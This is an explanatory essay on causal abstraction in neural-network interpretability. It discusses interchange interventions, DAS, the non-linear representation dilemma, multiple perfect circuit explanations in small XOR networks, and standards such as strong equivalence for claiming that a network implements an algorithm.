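| True, False | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.50 | False |
| False, True | 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.45 | False |
| False, False | 0 | 0 | −1 | False |

The candidate algorithm stores each input in its own variable, then checks whether both are True. The map assigns the first variable to H1 and the second to H2. Suppose the donor's inputs are True and False, and the recipient's are False and True. Copying the donor's first variable gives the algorithm two True values, so it outputs True, but copying H1 gives the network 0.45 + 0.5 − 1 = −0.05, so it outputs False.

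Sixteen ordered pairs of inputs and two variables give 32 possible transplants. The network and the algorithm give different outputs on six of them, so the network's accuracy is 26/32, or 81.25%.

Even that figure overstates how well the network matches the algorithm. The algorithm predicts False after 24 of the 32 transplants, so a network that always answered False would score 75%. A network that ignored every transplant would score the same, as would one that always gave the donor's answer. The prediction differs from both the donor's and the recipient's answers in only two cases, and the network gets both wrong.

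One step of training on such a transplant raised the accuracy to 100% without altering any of the four ordinary answers. The weights hardly changed, but under this map only the retrained network counts as implementing the algorithm.

### How the map changes the result

A low score may reflect a poor map. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes a second network for the same task, whose hidden units mix the two inputs by rotating them through 20°. The network's answers are all correct, but transplanting a single unit can produce an answer that differs from the algorithm's prediction. Copying H1 from a donor with two True inputs into a recipient with False and True gives an output of −0.26, so the network answers False where the algorithm predicts True. Rotating the hidden state back by 20°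 puts each input on its own coordinate, and transplants along these coordinates always give the predicted answer.

DAS can find such rotations automatically. The 2023 study used it on a network trained to decide, given two pairs of objects, whether both pairs match or neither does. DAS found a rotation with 100% accuracy for an algorithm that compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results.

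A transplant can score perfectly even when the activations don't contain the variable being tested. In another experiment, a language model judged whether one sentence implies another when the two differ in a single word, such as "dog" and "mammal". DAS again reached 100%, for a variable that records whether the first word entails the second. Further analysis showed that the activations held the identities of the two words, not the relation between them. The two words together determine the relation, so transplanting their identities had the predicted effect even though the model hadn't yet computed the relation at that point.

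### Testing only the answer

Every algorithm with the right outputs ends in a variable that holds the answer. If an experimenter tests only this variable and aligns it with the network's whole state at a late layer, the algorithm and the network will both give the donor's answer after every transplant.

If the network is always right, its accuracy is 100% for the algorithm that adds a and b first, for the one that adds b and c first, and for a table that lists all thousand sums of three digits. Replacing only the last position's vector may lower the score, but by the same amount for all three, because they all make the same prediction. An accuracy figure is informative only if it covers variables between the input and the answer, on inputs for which the candidate algorithms make different predictions.

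### Any algorithm in any network

Intermediate variables also stop distinguishing algorithms if the map is flexible enough. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove this for maps that rewrite each layer's state in new coordinates and can be reversed. The experimenter translates the donor's and recipient's states, swaps the coordinates that belong to a variable, and translates the result back. With no other restriction on the map, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

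- The possible inputs form a countable set, as texts and digital images do.
- Different inputs produce different states in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some state from which the later layers output it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each variable its own place in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

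Sutter and colleagues consider these conditions reasonable for modern networks. They prove, for example, that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps all inputs distinct, if one ignores rounding.

The proof goes through the network layer by layer. Only countably many states occur in a layer, and the real numbers are uncountable, so the map can give every state a code in which each coordinate identifies the whole state. Any one coordinate then determines the value of every variable the algorithm has computed so far.

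Swapping coordinates between two different states creates a combination that doesn't occur in that layer without a swap. In the proof, this combination can be translated back into any unused state, so it is assigned one from which the later layers output what the algorithm predicts. Each answer has uncountably many such states, so they never run out.

Suppose the digit-adding network B, which computes b + c first, also keeps copies of its digits, so that no two inputs share a state. The recipient's digits are 1, 5 and 1, and the donor's are 2, 3 and 4. The map codes the recipient's state as (r, r) and the donor's as (d, d), where each letter identifies a complete input. Transplanting the first coordinate gives (d, r). To convert this pair back into a network state, the map adds the donor's a + b, which is 5, to the recipient's c, which is 1, and returns a state from which network B prints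 6. Network B therefore passes the test for adding a and b first, even though the map did that addition.

The theorem shows only that such maps exist. To test whether an experimenter could learn them, Sutter and colleagues compared maps that select individual neurons, linear maps like those in DAS, and non-linear maps made from reversible neural networks.

The first experiments used a small network trained to compare two pairs. For algorithms that compare the objects within one or both pairs first, linear maps scored much lower in the third layer than in the first, while non-linear maps were nearly perfect in every layer. An experimenter who used only linear maps might infer that the comparisons happen in the early layers. The most flexible maps exceeded 80% accuracy even in networks with random weights. For an algorithm that stores the first object and computes everything else at the end,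 all the maps stayed near 50%, probably because the reversible networks were too small.

The other experiments used Pythia language models and sentences like the earlier ones about Mary and John. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the first or the second name is repeated. Of the four model sizes, only the two largest, with 160 and 410 million parameters, learned the task. But non-linear maps matched the algorithm perfectly to untrained versions of all four sizes.

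In the 410-million-parameter model, the most flexible map scored near 100% throughout training, even though the model began to learn the task only around step 3,000. The linear map's score rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A likely explanation is that an untrained model's state still contains the sentence, and that some states lead the model to output each name, so the map can do all the computation between the two. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names absent from its training data, accuracy was low, so the map had apparently learned how to handle particular names rather than how to change the variable in general.

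Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss information that a network encodes non-linearly, but unrestricted maps fit everything. Researchers have not agreed on how to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

### Several perfect matches in one small network

Simple maps don't guarantee a unique algorithm either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR has many equivalent formulas, such as "a or b, but not both" and "a without b, or b without a".

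The network was small enough for Méloux and colleagues to search its parts exhaustively. They found 85 circuits, or sub-networks, that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. On average, they could interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways. They also looked for groups of neurons that matched the variables of two candidate algorithms, and found 159 maps with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, including at least one for each algorithm.

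They then trained many networks on single logic gates. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of perfect maps from 8 to 3,700, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of perfect maps, perhaps because it left fewer neurons idle.

Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as a separate explanation, so the 159 maps are not 159 rival algorithms. A network can compute the same thing in two places, much as He and Wu's models split their work between two routes. The perfect scores for two different algorithms are a more serious problem. XOR has only four inputs apart from added noise, which gives the algorithms few chances to differ, and a richer task might distinguish them. But circuits can still be ambiguous in a larger network. The search found 3,209 valid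 circuits in the last layers of one that told handwritten zeros from ones.

Méloux and colleagues ask whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Several explanations may likewise serve equally well for predicting or controlling a network, but identifying the steps it took requires further criteria. Preferring the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in these experiments.

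### Restricting the maps

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) respond to the theorem by making implementation relative to a set of permitted maps. They use two circuits for comparing pairs to show why it matters which maps are permitted.

The two-step circuit computes B1, which is 1 if the first pair matches, and B2, which is 1 if the second pair matches. It outputs 1 if B1 and B2 are equal. The other circuit computes D1, which is the same as B1, and D2, which is the final answer. It computes D2 directly from the four inputs and copies it to the output. A map can still turn this circuit into the two-step one, because B2 is 1 exactly when D1 and D2 are equal.

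Suppose both pairs match in the recipient's input and neither matches in the donor's, so both answers are 1. The experimenter translates the states, transplants the donor's B1 and translates back:

| | B1 | B2 | D1 | D2, the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| recipient | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| donor | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| recipient with the donor's B1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The circuit outputs 0, as the two-step algorithm predicts. This hybrid answer differs from both the donor's and the recipient's, even though the transplant was made after the circuit had finished its computation. D2 was 1 in both runs, and the 0 arose when the map compared the two bits while translating back. A hybrid answer is therefore evidence of recombination in the network only if the map can't do the recombining. He and Wu's transplants avoid this problem because they copy whole messages without a fitted map.

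A linear map couldn't have produced the 0. It can only add up portions of the two states, and no threshold on a weighted sum can tell whether two bits are equal. One reason to permit only linear maps is therefore that they are less able to perform the algorithm themselves. Another is that later layers can probably use information more easily if a linear function can read it. Linear maps have also worked well in areas from arithmetic to factual recall. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly, although some features need more than one dimension.

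There are objections to requiring a linear map. Csordás and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences and found that a vector's direction stored a symbol while its size stored the symbol's position. A linear map can't separate the two. Sutter and colleagues point out that a method that assumes linear encoding can't establish that the encoding is linear. Their linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of a task.

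Linear maps are also weak protection when the algorithm is linear. Suppose network B's state is (a, b, c, b + c), and its later layers read only a and b + c. A reversible linear map can rewrite this state as (a + b, b, c, b + c). The recipient's digits 1, 5 and 1 give (6, 5, 1, 6), and replacing a + b with the donor's value of 5 gives (5, 5, 1, 6). Reversing the map subtracts b from a + b, so a becomes 0. Network B then adds 0 and 6 and prints 6, as it would if it had added a and b first.

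The same map works for any digits, even though network B never computes a + b. Checking whether the altered state is natural wouldn't help here, because (0, 5, 1, 6) is the network's state for the digits 0, 5 and 1.

### Representation and generalisation

The choice of maps also affects what a network's states can be said to represent. Geiger, Harding and Icard adopt the view that a state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information in the task, and the state can be wrong about it. In the two-step circuit, B2 can represent that two faces have the same expression. If B2 were 0 when both faces were smiling, it would be wrong, and so would the answer. If the maps allowed every algorithm to fit every network, networks would have far too many representations of this kind.

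Also, because a network can make errors, the best explanation may not be the one with the highest accuracy. A network might follow the two-step algorithm except for one pair of objects, which it wrongly treats as matching. An algorithm that includes this exception would fit the network perfectly. But only the simpler algorithm lets us describe the exception as a mistake, and it may better predict the network's behaviour on other objects.

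An experimenter can use any map that passes, even a contrived one, to control the network in terms of the algorithm's variables. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this as a minimal sense of "implement", but they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour. Researchers usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, and for this the map has to fit how the system itself handles information.

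Suppose a child can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If she follows the two-step algorithm, she should also be able to do this with pairs of arrows, as long as she can tell up from down. We can't make this prediction from a map that works like a lookup table of known inputs.

The evidence for this reply is mixed. Geiger, Harding and Icard say that even multi-layered reversible networks couldn't learn the maps in Sutter and colleagues' experiments. That was true for the algorithm that stores the first object, but the maps learned for the other algorithms were nearly perfect. The failure on unfamiliar names supports their reply better. They also cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who located variables with linear maps and used them to predict how models would perform on altered versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

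If generalisation is the test, an algorithm explains a network to some degree, and that degree depends on which new inputs matter. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this, and expect the right restrictions on maps to differ between tasks and between brains and artificial networks.

### Three standards for an algorithm claim

Matching outputs are enough when someone wants to know only what the network will answer within a certain range of inputs, and the algorithm gives the same answers throughout that range. The algorithm can then stand in for the network, whatever happens inside. In this sense, a regression network can be called "Bayesian" because of its predictions alone. But the argument doesn't cover inputs outside the range or a network that someone has edited. A late transplant adds nothing to the argument, because it only repeats an answer that the experimenter already has from the donor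 run.

A stricter standard requires the network to match the algorithm under intervention. The argument for it has three premises:

1. An algorithm implies what the output would be if its variables had other values.
2. Transplants test these implications in the network.
3. The permitted maps are too simple to produce the predicted answers themselves.

If all three premises hold and the network passes the test for every variable, it implements the algorithm. The theorem shows that this conclusion doesn't follow without the third premise, and network B shows that restricting maps to linear ones isn't always enough. The second premise is doubtful when a transplant acts through a dormant route. A successful late transplant confirms only the answer, a variable that all the candidate algorithms share. Whether the network implements a particular one remains open until someone tests the intermediate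 variables.

The strictest standard requires the network's steps to correspond to the algorithm's. Zenon Pylyshyn, a cognitive scientist, called this strong equivalence, and called systems that only have the same outputs weakly equivalent. The argument for this standard is that an algorithm is a particular series of steps, and two systems can take different steps yet agree on every output and, given a convenient map, on every transplant, so such agreement can't prove that a network implements the algorithm. By this standard, network B doesn't implement the algorithm that adds a and b first, and the circuit that computes D2 directly doesn't implement the two-step comparison.

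Evidence for strong equivalence must show the network carrying out the algorithm's operations. For addition, some part of the network must receive a and b and produce their sum before c has any effect, and later parts must use that sum in ordinary runs. He and Wu gathered this kind of evidence when they changed the facts in each module's memory. A late transplant can't provide it because the network may already have finished the disputed steps.

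Strong equivalence is difficult to judge because it is unclear what counts as one step. A transformer layer performs many operations at once, and the clock and pizza methods for modular addition are either two algorithms or one, depending on the level of description. Anyone who claims strong equivalence therefore has to specify the basic operations before testing the network. Otherwise critics can always cite a finer difference, which supporters can always dismiss by choosing a coarser description.
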